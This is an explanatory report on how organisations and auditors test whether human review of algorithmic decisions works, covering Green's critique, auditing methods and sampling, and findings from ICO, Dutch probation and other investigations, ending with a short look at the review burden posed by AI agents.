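Some critics would say that organisations shouldn't rely so heavily on human review, however well they measure it. Ben Green makes this argument most fully in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, so the policies make flawed tools look safe and let the people who chose the tools escape responsibility.

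He argues that if an algorithm is so unreliable that staff have to override it often, the agency should improve it or stop using it. If it is more accurate than the staff, he says, their overrides will tend to make decisions worse. In either case, he thinks a call for more overrides deflects criticism without solving the problem.

Green's main legal example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion as the safeguard. It also upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose unless it changes sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so.

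He discusses responsibility through the case of a Black man in Detroit who was wrongfully arrested after the police's facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not decided to buy the system.

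Later evidence mostly supports Green's view of how well people override. The bail study, published two years after his article, found what he would have predicted for nine judges in ten. His point about blame also stands, regardless of the override statistics.

The Allegheny study is the best evidence against Green's argument, and Green acknowledges that the screeners there overrode many of the tool's errors. The fault was in the live data, so a public review of the model before launch might well have missed it. Someone looking at the correct records could have noticed that a score was too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that technical faults are always a risk and that organisations should design tools to help people catch them. This supports having reviewers as well as prior approval, and Green does not want to abolish review either.

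A tool can also be better than people on average but worse on an identifiable group of cases, which weakens the dilemma. For example, the credit model might be more accurate than reviewers for salaried applicants but less accurate for seasonal workers. Fixing the model would be better, as Green says, but the developer may need six months, and people will apply for loans in the meantime. Withdrawing the model wouldn't guarantee better decisions either, because people generally do worse alone than with AI.

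Green's most practical demand is that agencies show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a tool, and publish that evidence for democratic approval. A private lender has no voters to ask, but it could still test its oversight before a launch. It could give its reviewers seeded cases and report to the board the detection rate, the false override rate, and the error rate with and without review. If the reviewers made no difference, the board would have to decide whether it would still use the model without citing human review as a safeguard.

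### The dispute over agreement

Regulators and businesses disagree about what it means when reviewers almost always agree with a tool. In its *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (July 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to consider whether a person has "the practical ability and authority to override", not whether they routinely do so. The Chamber argued that someone who exercises independent judgement should count as a real decision-maker even if they frequently agree with the tool. It suggested that businesses could prove this with documented review processes, training and the technical means to override.

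Some regulators treat routine agreement as a warning sign. Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial centre with its own data protection rules, tells organisations to analyse how often and why reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output, and to flag reviewers who routinely agree with it (*Data subject rights*, 2025). According to Green, the ICO and European data protection authorities go further, warning in their guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

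The Chamber is right that frequent agreement proves nothing by itself, since good reviewers will usually agree with a good tool. If a regulator set a maximum agreement rate, Team B would meet it as easily as Team A. The maximum would also penalise organisations for buying accurate tools, and their reviewers could meet it by overriding a few cases at random.

The ability to override also proves little. The Polish counsellors rarely used it, while the bail judges used it freely and mostly made things worse. A business could satisfy the Chamber's test with a policy, a training record and a working override button. The Chamber seems to see part of this problem, because elsewhere in the same letter it lists "documented consideration of the consumer's specific circumstances" among the factors that make a review meaningful. Such documentation is evidence of what the reviewer did, which the authority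 to override doesn't provide on its own.

An override rate is more informative when an organisation can also estimate the tool's error rate, because reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of decisions they override. If the lender's model is wrong on 20% of referred cases and reviewers override 4.9%, they correct at most about a quarter of its errors. In Poland, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, so if the formula was wrong just 5% of the time, they corrected at most 12% of its errors.

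ADGM's approach is therefore reasonable if a flagged reviewer is tested before being judged. When one of the lender's reviewers agrees with the model on 99% of her cases, a manager could first check whether she gets easier files. If she doesn't, the manager could seed 20 errors into her cases over the next month or two. If she catches 15 of them, she has probably been agreeing for good reasons. If she catches only two, she needs help, and the manager should find out whether she lacks time, training or information before blaming her.

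## How do auditors test these controls?

The lender's board and its regulators need to know whether the controls behind all 20 reviewers worked throughout the year. They usually learn this from an audit, since a manager who seeds errors into one reviewer's cases tests only that reviewer. The auditor may work for the lender's internal audit department, an outside firm or a regulator.

### The order of work

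Auditors generally start by finding out what a control is meant to do. They then judge its design effectiveness (whether it would work if people followed it) and confirm that the organisation has implemented it. Finally, they test its operating effectiveness (whether people did follow it during the audit period).

The lender's reviewers may approve refused loans of up to $15,000. To test this rule, the auditor reads the delegation matrix and asks the head of lending operations how the rule works. To judge the rule's design, she checks how many refused applications are above the limit. If most are, reviewers have too little authority even if everyone follows the rule. She then tries an override in the software and checks what happened to the year's real overrides, including any that a manager reversed.

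Auditors save work by checking a control's design before testing its operation, because a clean result for a badly designed control would only show that staff had followed a bad rule all year. The check that the control exists is easy to skip, but it would reveal software limits that don't match the policy.

The ICO's guide to its own AI audits describes a similar process. Its auditors ask for policies, training modules and risk registers in advance, and may meet key staff to assess the design of the controls. They then interview people, watch them work, look at performance figures and, where appropriate, test controls. The inspection lasts three to five days, and a draft report usually follows within 10 to 15 working days. The organisation accepts, partly accepts or rejects each recommendation, and the ICO publishes a summary. Most audits are voluntary, though the ICO can compel one. The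 ICO acknowledges in the guide that such a short inspection cannot be conclusive.

### A test for each control

The lender's auditor could test the four controls like this.

| Control | Evidence to request | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing: enough reviewers to give each case the 25 minutes it needs | The study behind the 25 minutes, rotas, leave records, the review log and backlog reports | Compare logged minutes per case with the time the task needs, by month and by reviewer | Nobody has timed the task, or typical reviews fall well below 25 minutes in some months |
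| Training: only people who have passed the current test review cases | Course materials, dated test results and the review log | Match each name in the log to a pass dated before the review | Someone reviewed cases before passing, or the course leaves out the model's known errors |
| Authority: reviewers can approve refused loans of up to $15,000 | The delegation matrix, software permissions, and the log of overrides and reversals | Try an override in the live system under a reviewer's permissions, and trace past overrides to the letters applicants received | The software blocks a permitted override, or a manager reversed one without recording a reason |
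| Information: reviewers can see the case evidence and the model's limits | The case screen, reviewer guidance, registry and developer's notices | Ask reviewers to explain the model's limits from the material provided | Reviewers cannot find a known error, or the guidance describes an old version |

Auditors need to check logged review times against the hours reviewers worked, because a reviewer may leave a file open over lunch. If the lender had only 12 reviewers, each with 110 productive hours a month, they would have 1,320 hours in total. To complete all 4,400 reviews in that time, they could spend no more than 18 minutes on each on average, so a log showing an average of 25 minutes would have to be wrong.

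The dates in training records matter as much as the names. Suppose a reviewer started work on Tuesday 3 March and passed the test on Friday 20 March. A year-end list of trained staff would include her, but at 11 reviews a day, she would have completed about 140 reviews before she qualified. The lender may need to recheck those.

The auditor needs a fictitious applicant for the override test, so that no money leaves the lender. She uses a reviewer's permissions to approve a $12,000 loan that the model refused, then checks that the system produces an approval letter. She checks again the next morning, in case an overnight update has restored the model's decision. She also tries to approve a $16,000 loan and to refuse one that the model approved. The software should block both decisions and let her refer the applications to a team leader.

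Auditors should use an open-book test for access to information. An experienced reviewer may know about the seasonal income error because a colleague told her, even though the guidance doesn't mention it. The auditor should therefore ask her to show where it is documented. If she can't, the lender's next hire won't find it either.

### How many files to check

The auditor can use software to match the names and dates in all 48,000 of the lender's referred cases each year. She needs a sample for tests that require someone to read the files, such as checking whether the evidence supports the reviewer's reason code.

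If 5% of the files fail this check, the chance that a random sample of 59 files contains no failures is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. An auditor who finds no failures in 59 files can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the files fail. To allow for one failure, she needs 93 files.

| Exceptions allowed | Files needed | Chance of failing a control that works 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45% |
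| 1 | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 13% |

The smallest sample takes the least work, but a good control will often fail it. The auditor must also choose the sample size before she starts. If she checks 59 files, finds one exception and then extends the sample to 93, her confidence is about 92.5%, because she has given a bad control two chances to pass.

Even after a pass, nearly 5% of the 48,000 files, or about 2,400, could have failed. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% fail, the auditor would need 299 files without an exception. A random sample can also miss a short-lived problem. If reviewers skipped the evidence in a quarter of December's cases, a sample of 59 from the whole year would have a 29% chance of including none of them. The auditor could take extra files from busy months, when reviewers are most likely to skip steps.

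### What a signature proves

Many audits of human review sample the sign-offs. The auditor picks 59 cases, finds a reviewer's name, a date and the word "agreed" on each, and reports no exceptions. This is evidence that the lender records its reviews, but it is almost no evidence of their quality. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the denials that ProPublica reported on, but they signed them, so a sample of 59 would presumably have passed.

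Auditors can better assess the quality of reviews through re-performance, which means redoing the reviews and comparing results. This works like the lender's blind second reviews, except that a credit expert outside the reviewer pool gives the second opinion. At 25 minutes a file, re-performing 59 files takes about 25 hours.

Re-performance tests the final decisions better than it tests the reviewers. If the model is wrong on 5% of cases, a sample of 59 files will contain only about three of its errors. That is too few to show whether reviewers usually catch them, so the auditor has to plant more.

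The ICO's published description of "mystery shopping" is hard to follow, but a 2022 working paper for its auditors describes it as a test in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading data that should lead the human to disagree with the AI. This resembles the seeded cases that a manager might use, but an auditor can start earlier in the process. She could submit a loan application from a fictitious hotel worker whose pay records contradict the income figure that reaches the model. She would learn whether the system refers the case, the screen shows the reviewer the pay records, the reviewer approves the loan and the right letter goes out. If these steps fail, she can appeal as the applicant and see whether anyone replies.

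The auditor would need help from inside the lender, because a fictitious person has no credit report and might set off fraud checks. The test also takes reviewers' time away from real applicants.

### The ICO's toolkit

The ICO's published toolkit has two control measures on human review. The first is that review should be meaningful, by people with the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions. To meet it, the ICO expects an organisation to:

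- assess regularly where human review would help most;
- write a test plan with its criteria, sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance for errors;
- log every override with the reasons, and report test results to senior management;
- give reviewers suitable qualifications, training and enough time;
- make reviewers independent and able to influence senior decisions, with reporting lines in their job descriptions.

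The requirement to influence senior decisions is hard to meet for someone who reviews 11 loans a day. The lender could try to meet it by showing that reviewers' reason codes reach the validation team and lead to changes in the model. An auditor could ask for an example of such a change.

The other control measure is meant to stop reviewers from making the AI system worse when a model learns from their decisions. If one reviewer wrongly upheld every refusal of a seasonal worker, a later version of the model could learn to do the same. The ICO expects separate review processes at the developer and the deployer, a log of what reviewers considered, tests on a sample of decisions, and a way to reopen cases if there is a "rogue" reviewer. By the same reasoning, the lender should remove mystery shopping cases from its records before anyone uses those records to train a model.

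Under this second measure, the ICO lists mystery shopping only as an option to consider. An organisation can therefore meet the ICO's published expectations without testing its reviewers on a planted error.

Auditors following the working paper would also look for a documented analysis of how long a meaningful review should take, which would give them the benchmark for the staffing test. They would further look for checks on whether reviewers made the right decision, comparisons between human and AI decisions, and periodic tests of the fallback. Suggested evidence includes mystery shopping reports and audits of contractors' reviewers, on both live and closed cases. The paper was due for review by March 2024, so the ICO's auditors may now use a different version.

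The paper's scoring can hide a failed control, because its template scores each control from 1 (green) to 4 (red) and averages the scores for each subject. Human review has four controls: the reviewers' knowledge, authority and independence; periodic checks on their work; protection against errors they introduce; and a fallback. An organisation that scored red on the first and green on the others would average 1.75. Judging by the template's sample entries, that would earn "reasonable" assurance, even if the reviewers had no power to change anything. Auditors should make the reviewers' authority to override decisions a condition of passing.

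### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS published its checklist in May 2026 to help EU institutions assess their own oversight, and says the checklist is not a formal compliance tool. One part applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people. The other adds controls for staff who supervise a system and can suspend it or disregard its decisions.

The lender has already adopted many of its items, such as the competency matrix and the limit on workload. The most useful items for an auditor are those that produce figures. The EDPS recommends setting performance indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and reporting them to management. It also recommends measuring how quickly staff react, documenting how often they agree with each other, and analysing every override.

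The checklist is firmer about planted errors than the ICO's published toolkit. It includes regular "anomaly injections", with a record of how accurately and quickly staff responded each time, provided the tests don't harm anyone or make staff perform worse. It also includes periodic internal audits of decision logs and an independent outside audit that covers the staff's work as well as the technology.

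The checklist's main limitation is that an organisation can tick most boxes without reaching any particular standard. It sets no minimum detection rate or maximum caseload. An auditor could use a completed copy as a list of claims to test.

| Ticked box | Weak evidence that might lie behind it | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have a maximum workload per shift | A limit of 40 cases in seven hours | Work out the time per case (10.5 minutes) and compare it with the time needed |
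| The task description mentions the power to override | One sentence in a job description | Try an override |
| The organisation records and analyses all overrides | A monthly chart | Ask what changed because of it |
| Staff face regular anomaly injections | One easy exercise a year | Read the planted cases and the results |

Like Green, the EDPS thinks an organisation should not use a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly, so a very large number of justified overrides should count against the system in an audit.

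### General standards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management published in 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities and authority, make sure that people are competent, keep evidence of their competence and carry out internal audits. Its guidance suggests, but doesn't require, using human reviewers with authority to override an AI system's decisions. A certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system, but not that the organisation's reviewers catch errors.

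ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that issue those certificates, including how competent their auditors must be. A lender choosing a certifier could ask whether it meets this standard.

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and offers no certification. Version 1.0, from January 2023, overlaps considerably with the lender's four controls. It calls for defined roles in human oversight, processes to assess whether operators are proficient, documentation of a system's limits, and people responsible for overriding or switching off a system that does not work as intended. It has no caseload figures or pass marks, so an auditor has to supply them.

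The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) has a framework that covers the governance, management and auditing of AI, according to its *Artificial intelligence in internal auditing*. It recently added practical support tools, as IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) reported in August. The framework addresses AI governance as a whole, and testing a single control, such as the $15,000 limit, is a much narrower task.

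### The insurance regulators' questionnaire

US state insurance regulators have been developing a more specific tool through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Twelve states began piloting it in 2026. Version 5.0, a draft in the August papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), is called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The NAIC (2026) planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at its autumn meeting.

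The supplement is a set of optional questionnaires that regulators can use when examining an insurer. For AI systems that directly affect consumers, the draft's questions cover whether a human is in the loop, whether volumes are high, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The question about staff cuts is useful because an insurer that halved its claims team would have to explain who still had time to review. Other questions cover staff training on AI, how the insurer makes its models explainable, and the limitations of high-risk models.

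None of the questionnaires includes a question about whether the human in the loop can override the system or how long each review takes. An insurer whose doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could truthfully answer that a human was in the loop. Regulators can add their own questions and could easily include these two.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told the working group in August that when he asks about AI governance, the most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He mostly hears this in conversation and has seen little documentation. He thought a company should be able to produce an example of a person who challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. Asking for an example is a good start, but one example only proves that an override is possible. The auditor still has to find out what happened in the rest of the year.

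Connecticut may require more than a questionnaire. In December, Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* that insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorised AI actions.

### Independence, competence and access

Auditors should not assess their own work, so if the lender's internal auditors helped write the reviewers' entry test, someone else should evaluate it. The IIA's professional standards presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if she assesses an activity she was responsible for in the previous 12 months. Outside auditors have a different conflict of interest, because the lender pays them and can hire another firm next year. The ICO avoids this conflict because it does not charge for its audits, but it agrees the scope in consultation with the organisation. Human review is one of 13 areas that may be in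 scope, so if a published summary doesn't mention it, the ICO may not have examined it.

Few people have all the skills these tests need. According to the ICO's guide, ICO auditors train in internal audit and may then take a qualification in information security. Their backgrounds include data protection casework, policing, banking and financial audit. This prepares them well to test logs and permissions, but an audit team also needs a credit expert to redo a loan decision, or a doctor to redo a treatment decision.

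An auditor's access depends partly on who chooses the evidence. In an ICO audit, the organisation draws up the interview schedule in consultation with the auditors, so the lender might put forward its most confident reviewers. An auditor would learn more by interviewing five reviewers chosen at random from the log, and by talking to someone who has recently left and has less reason to fear a manager.

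The developer can also limit an audit. Imsirovic told the working group that insurers can find it much harder to negotiate contracts that give them testing rights and notice of important updates. If the lender has no right to test the model, its auditor probably has none either.

### Do audits reward paperwork?

Some critics doubt that audits improve the work they check. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that organisations reshape their work to make it easy to audit, while auditors come to examine systems of control rather than the work itself. This could easily happen with human review. A lender that knows its auditor will check every file for a written reason can give reviewers stock sentences to paste in.

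The objection holds for audits that check only policies and signatures. Imsirovic similarly said that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. The objection applies less to a test in which the auditor tries to override the model or submits a misleading application, because good paperwork won't help the lender pass. Redoing past decisions is also hard to prepare for, since the reviewer made them months earlier without knowing which ones the auditor would choose.

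Auditors still need records, but record-keeping takes time away from review. If the lender responded to an audit by asking for two more minutes of notes on every case, its reviewers would spend another 147 hours a month writing, or 8% of their review time. The lender could avoid much of this writing by having the software record which documents each reviewer opened and when, and what she changed. An auditor could then search for decisions that a reviewer made without opening the bank statements, and for written reasons repeated word for word in hundreds of files.

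## What have audits and investigations found?

Outside examiners who studied human review in real organisations mostly read documents and talked to staff, and rarely planted errors or redid decisions. Even so, they found reviewers who barely looked at some cases, and others who worked for years with a faulty tool.

### Employers who thought a person was deciding

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, is about employers that use automated tools to sift job applicants. According to its *Introduction*, ICO staff contacted 37 employers that seemed likely to use such tools, met 16 by video and corresponded with the other 21. They read privacy notices and risk assessments, and some employers demonstrated their software. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO describes the work as "not an audit or investigation".

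Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions that people made. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates.

According to *Meaningful human involvement*, the chapter on reviewers in the ICO's report, employers usually had software score each candidate and a hiring manager look at the scores on a dashboard and select people for the next stage. Employers counted this as human involvement, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

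In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time. Green candidates in the same round may have had a proper review.

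This manager had the authority to choose, access to the answers and the right instructions, but probably lacked time, or a reason to spend it on people the tool had ranked last. Elsewhere in the report, the ICO gives the example of a company that gets about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending five minutes on each would take 833 hours, or more than seven months for one person with the 110 productive hours a month that the lender assumes. Telling managers to review everyone achieves little if nobody has set aside the hours to do it.

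Average review times can hide cursory reviews. If a manager spends 12 minutes on each of 20 green candidates and 10 seconds on each of 80 red ones, the average is about two and a half minutes. An auditor would have to look at the two groups separately to see that most candidates got almost no attention. The lender could likewise look separately at the applications its model recommends approving and those it recommends refusing.

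The ICO also considered whether it is enough for people to help design a tool. Managers and psychologists often help set the weights behind a score, but they do so long before anyone applies, so they can't change the outcome for a particular candidate.

The ICO was more lenient about yes-or-no questions that filter people out at the start, such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK. It reasons in *Key findings*, another chapter of the report, that the software is enforcing a fixed rule without evaluating the person, so the result is not a "decision" in the legal sense. That seems sensible for the right to work, but less so for a question about required skills, because an applicant who misreads the question may never reach a person who could spot the mistake.

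All 16 employers agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations, and the ICO asked for evidence that they had done so. Employers can either give every candidate a meaningful review or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards, including a way to contest the result. Providing the safeguards will often be cheaper, since many employers already had a procedure for contesting hiring decisions. It may also be better for candidates than a nominal review, though only those who contest the result will reach a human reviewer.

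### Developers who left the checking to customers

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited developers of AI recruitment tools, with their consent, by reading policies and design documents and interviewing staff. It published the results in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024).

Most developers had people check the tool's outputs at some point. Staff who did this as a formal stage had learned what to check, how to record a problem and what to do about it. Those who did it informally typically had no training, and their reviews were neither consistent nor thorough.

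One developer's tool searched a large database for people who might suit a vacancy. The developer did not check the results itself and relied on recruiters to report unsuitable suggestions, but it had not made this clear to them or given them a way to report anything. A recruiter could reasonably have assumed that the developer was checking the results.

Other developers tracked how many grades recruiters changed, and reviewed the changed grades along with a random sample of the grades their tools gave. The lender similarly used reason codes to find faults in its model, but here the developers get the evidence directly.

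The developers had designed these AI recruitment tools to support recruiters, not replace them. The ICO learned how some employers actually used such tools only when it spoke to employers. An auditor who looked only at the intended design could have concluded that people were making the decisions.

The ICO made 296 recommendations across all subjects. Developers accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part, and the ICO later followed up with developers that still had significant risks or compliance problems. The acceptance rate shows that the developers were willing to cooperate, but it doesn't measure how much their reviews improved.

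### The Dutch probation service

The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published the most detailed of these examinations, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("risky use of algorithms"), in February 2026. It covers the three organisations that make up the country's probation service, which advise courts and prosecutors about suspects and offenders. Staff must use a tool called OxRec to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. The tool gives a percentage and rates the risk as low, medium or high. Staff then make their own final judgement, which may differ from the tool's estimate.

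The inspectorate worked on the case from January to October 2025. It read documents, analysed data, simulated the tool and interviewed five probation workers. These sources gave different impressions of how much control the staff had.

| Source | What the inspectorate learned |
|---|---|
| Manuals and training material | The tool only supports staff, who may depart from its result if they give reasons |
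| A training podcast | Staff should use both, but their own judgement is as reliable as tossing a coin |
| Interviews | Staff gave the tool as much weight as their own view, and it sometimes settled doubtful cases; some stressed that they could still depart from it |
| Records from 2023 and 2024 | The final judgement matched the tool's category in 78% of cases |
| Checks on the software | Three faults meant that the tool had not worked as intended since 2018 |

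The simulations suggested that about 21% of people would have been in a different, usually higher, risk category if the software had worked properly. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the software had swapped the formulas for suspects and convicted people, did not properly account for drug use, and left out serious psychological problems. The article also says the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", but the inspectorate estimated how often the faults changed the risk category, not how often the tool wrongly predicted whether someone would reoffend.

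Staff disagreed with the tool in 22% of cases, and the faults affected almost the same share. The totals don't show whether these were the same cases. If they were, staff caught nearly every mistake, but if there was no overlap, they caught none and may have added errors of their own. The inspectorate could not establish what staff would have concluded without the tool. One way to investigate this would be to compare the final judgements in affected and unaffected cases, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with the faulty scores at the Allegheny hotline.

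The training prepared staff poorly to catch the faults. For cases where the tool rated the risk as low and the worker thought it was medium, the podcast suggested checking whether the tool's percentage was only a point or two short of medium, and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly. The tool usually erred by rating people too low, so a worker who followed this advice could have lowered a correct judgement to match a wrong score. The advice might be reasonable for a tool that worked properly.

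The software also did not show staff which factors had contributed most to a person's result, and the inspectorate found that staff had not learned enough about how OxRec worked to judge when it was less reliable. Staff saw the result immediately before they had to give their final judgement, and the inspectorate thought this could anchor them to it.

Showing staff the factors behind a score may not be enough to make their judgement more independent of the tool. The service used three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, and staff could see how many points each answer added. Their final judgement matched those tools' combined result in 82.1% of cases, slightly more often than with OxRec. The inspectorate found no software faults in these tools, so staff may have had less to correct.

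Nobody had clear responsibility for the tools. Knowledge about them was scattered across the three organisations, which had no routine for revalidating the tools and too few software tests to find the faults. The service maintained that OxRec was not an AI system because it did not keep learning, so the service had taken no steps to meet the EU AI Act, which the inspectorate thinks does apply.

The inspectorate told the service's directors about its first findings in July 2025. The directors began to correct the software and improve governance, and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate of 43,500 uses a year, staff would have used the tool about 25,000 times between those dates, though perhaps not every use involved all the faults. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a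 briefing note for the responsible minister, explains that a pause affected many workers' daily routine and needed careful preparation.

During the pause, staff continue to assess risk with their usual structured method, and a colleague, rather than the tool, may check the result. The service plans to resume using OxRec after making the improvements. Jessica Westerik, director of the largest of the three organisations, called the findings "very confrontational". She could not rule out that the tool had led to early releases or longer sentences but thought it very unlikely. Her view is hard to check because the inspectorate did not investigate how much OxRec influenced the service's advice or how courts weighed that advice.

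### Who could get into the system

National audit offices tend to look at an organisation's systems as a whole, so they may say little about individual reviewers. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) assessed nine algorithms at nine public bodies against a list of basic requirements. Some were simple, such as one that matched traffic fines to addresses. Others made part of a decision, such as the housing benefit software that approved clear cases and sent doubtful ones to an official.

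Three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements. Six of the nine bodies did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. People with no role in a decision might therefore be able to alter the data behind it, which is a different problem from the usual concern that reviewers see too little. A reviewer who carefully checks a housing benefit claim can still reach the wrong answer if someone has changed the income on file.

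The auditors also found that the migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing with the suppliers who was responsible for what. The identity office could not independently verify that its algorithm assessed the quality of passport photographs correctly, so its staff would have struggled to challenge the tool however much authority they had.

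The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with these bodies on the shortcomings. But in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because they seemed to be at odds with the state secretary's intentions.

They also warned against assuming that switching an algorithm off is safer. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse.

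### When a second examiner checks the first

New York City requires employers to commission an annual bias audit of certain hiring tools and publish a summary. The law does not require tests of human reviewers, but a review of its enforcement shows how much findings can depend on the examiner. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the New York State Comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

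The department's staff had a formal workbook for enforcement and could have consulted the city's technology office, but the auditors found that they used neither. The auditors also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, a problem that reading the complaints procedure would not have revealed. The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised to train staff who handle complaints and to hold interviews and tool demonstrations where appropriate.

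The Comptroller's office has also audited state agencies' use of AI. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*, an article by the algorithm-auditing company BABL AI, reports that some staff had learned to use their AI tools but none had learned about risks such as bias. None of the agencies had regularly audited its systems for accuracy, bias or reliability.

The ICO (2025) audited facial recognition at South Wales Police and Gwent Police and found "a high level of assurance" that their procedures complied with data protection law. It was satisfied that trained staff oversaw the technology. The forces still had to record more accurately how long they kept data and review their policies regularly, according to Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*.

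The auditors examined governance, including staff training, and did not assess the technology in detail. They also observed a pilot in which officers started facial recognition checks themselves. The ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025) explains that they gave feedback on the pilot but made no formal recommendations because it was new. Nothing suggests that the Welsh forces' software had a hidden fault, but this kind of audit could easily have missed one like OxRec's. Results elsewhere were less even. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that ICO audits of a sample of forces in England and Wales found mixed compliance.

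### Which controls fail, and which nobody checks

Examiners found training inadequate more often than any other control. Informal reviewers at the recruitment developers had none, the New York agencies' training left out risks, and Dutch probation workers were taught to doubt themselves more than the tool. Organisations usually had some training, but it explained how to use the tool, not how to recognise its mistakes. The hiring managers in the ICO's case study are a partial exception, because they had the right instruction but didn't follow it.

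Training may have received the worst findings partly because it is easy to examine. An auditor can review the slides or listen to the podcast in an afternoon. Staffing is much harder to judge from documents, and these examiners looked at it less than any other control. The ICO worried that high volumes made managers rely on scores, but neither its findings on human review nor the inspectorate's include caseloads or minutes per candidate. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether the hiring managers had too little time or chose to spend it elsewhere.

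Examiners assessed authority mainly by asking whether staff could depart from the tool's result. Probation workers and hiring managers could. These findings do not show whether workers who often did so faced negative consequences. Lawsuits may give better evidence on this, because a court can order a company to produce records that it would not volunteer. But the cases against UnitedHealth and Cigna have not yet produced a ruling on whether the reviewers really decided anything.

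Findings also depend on who is asked. In a government survey cited in the ICO's draft impact assessment, 84% of organisations that use AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. The ICO's view of the 37 employers was far less favourable, though the two groups aren't comparable because the survey covered all kinds of AI. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In another survey cited by the ICO, of 1,000 people who work in HR and recruitment, 37% said they fully automated rejections. An employer that checks only the candidates it is inclined to hire may still truthfully report that it checks the tool's outputs.

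Documents corrected some of these accounts but supported others that were too generous. The probation service's manuals described the tool as only supporting staff, which the interviews partly contradicted. A check of the software found the most serious problem, which neither the manuals nor the staff had revealed in seven years. If the inspectorate had only interviewed staff, it might have recommended better training in a tool that was giving wrong results. Auditors therefore have reason to test the tool and the reviewers together.

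Of the methods used, direct observation of reviewers has the least evidence behind it. Some employers showed the ICO their software, and the ICO watched the police pilot, but none of the examiners reported a detection rate or planted a wrong recommendation to see whether a reviewer would catch it. The test calls in New York came closest, but they tested a telephone line rather than reviewers.

These cases can't show how common the failures are, because the examiners chose whom to examine. The ICO looked for employers that appeared in developers' case studies or whose websites suggested automated decisions, so its 16 out of 37 is not an estimate for all British employers. The Court of Audit looked for algorithms with a high risk and a large effect on the public. That would tend to make the results look worse than average. The ICO's audits of developers required consent, which could make the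 results look better than average, since a developer with something to hide had good reason to refuse.

The examinations also mostly cover hiring, policing and public services. A lender could learn from the hiring managers who skipped the red candidates, but it would need to check its own logs to find out whether loan officers skip refusals just as often.

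## What changes when AI agents act all day?

The hiring managers and probation workers in these investigations had one result to review at a time. An AI agent, by contrast, works towards a goal by planning and carrying out a series of actions, such as opening files, sending emails and changing records, often with little human involvement.

Suppose the lender uses an agent to prepare the 4,000 cases it refers to reviewers each month. The agent reads each application, asks for documents, works out the applicant's income, updates the file and drafts a letter. That takes about 30 actions per case, or 120,000 a month. If reviewers spent one minute approving each action, they would need 2,000 hours a month for approvals alone, before deciding any loans. The 20 reviewers have only 1,870 hours between them.

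Small error rates also add up over a long series of actions. If each action is right 99.5% of the time and mistakes are independent, 14% of cases will contain at least one mistake, or about 560 cases a month.

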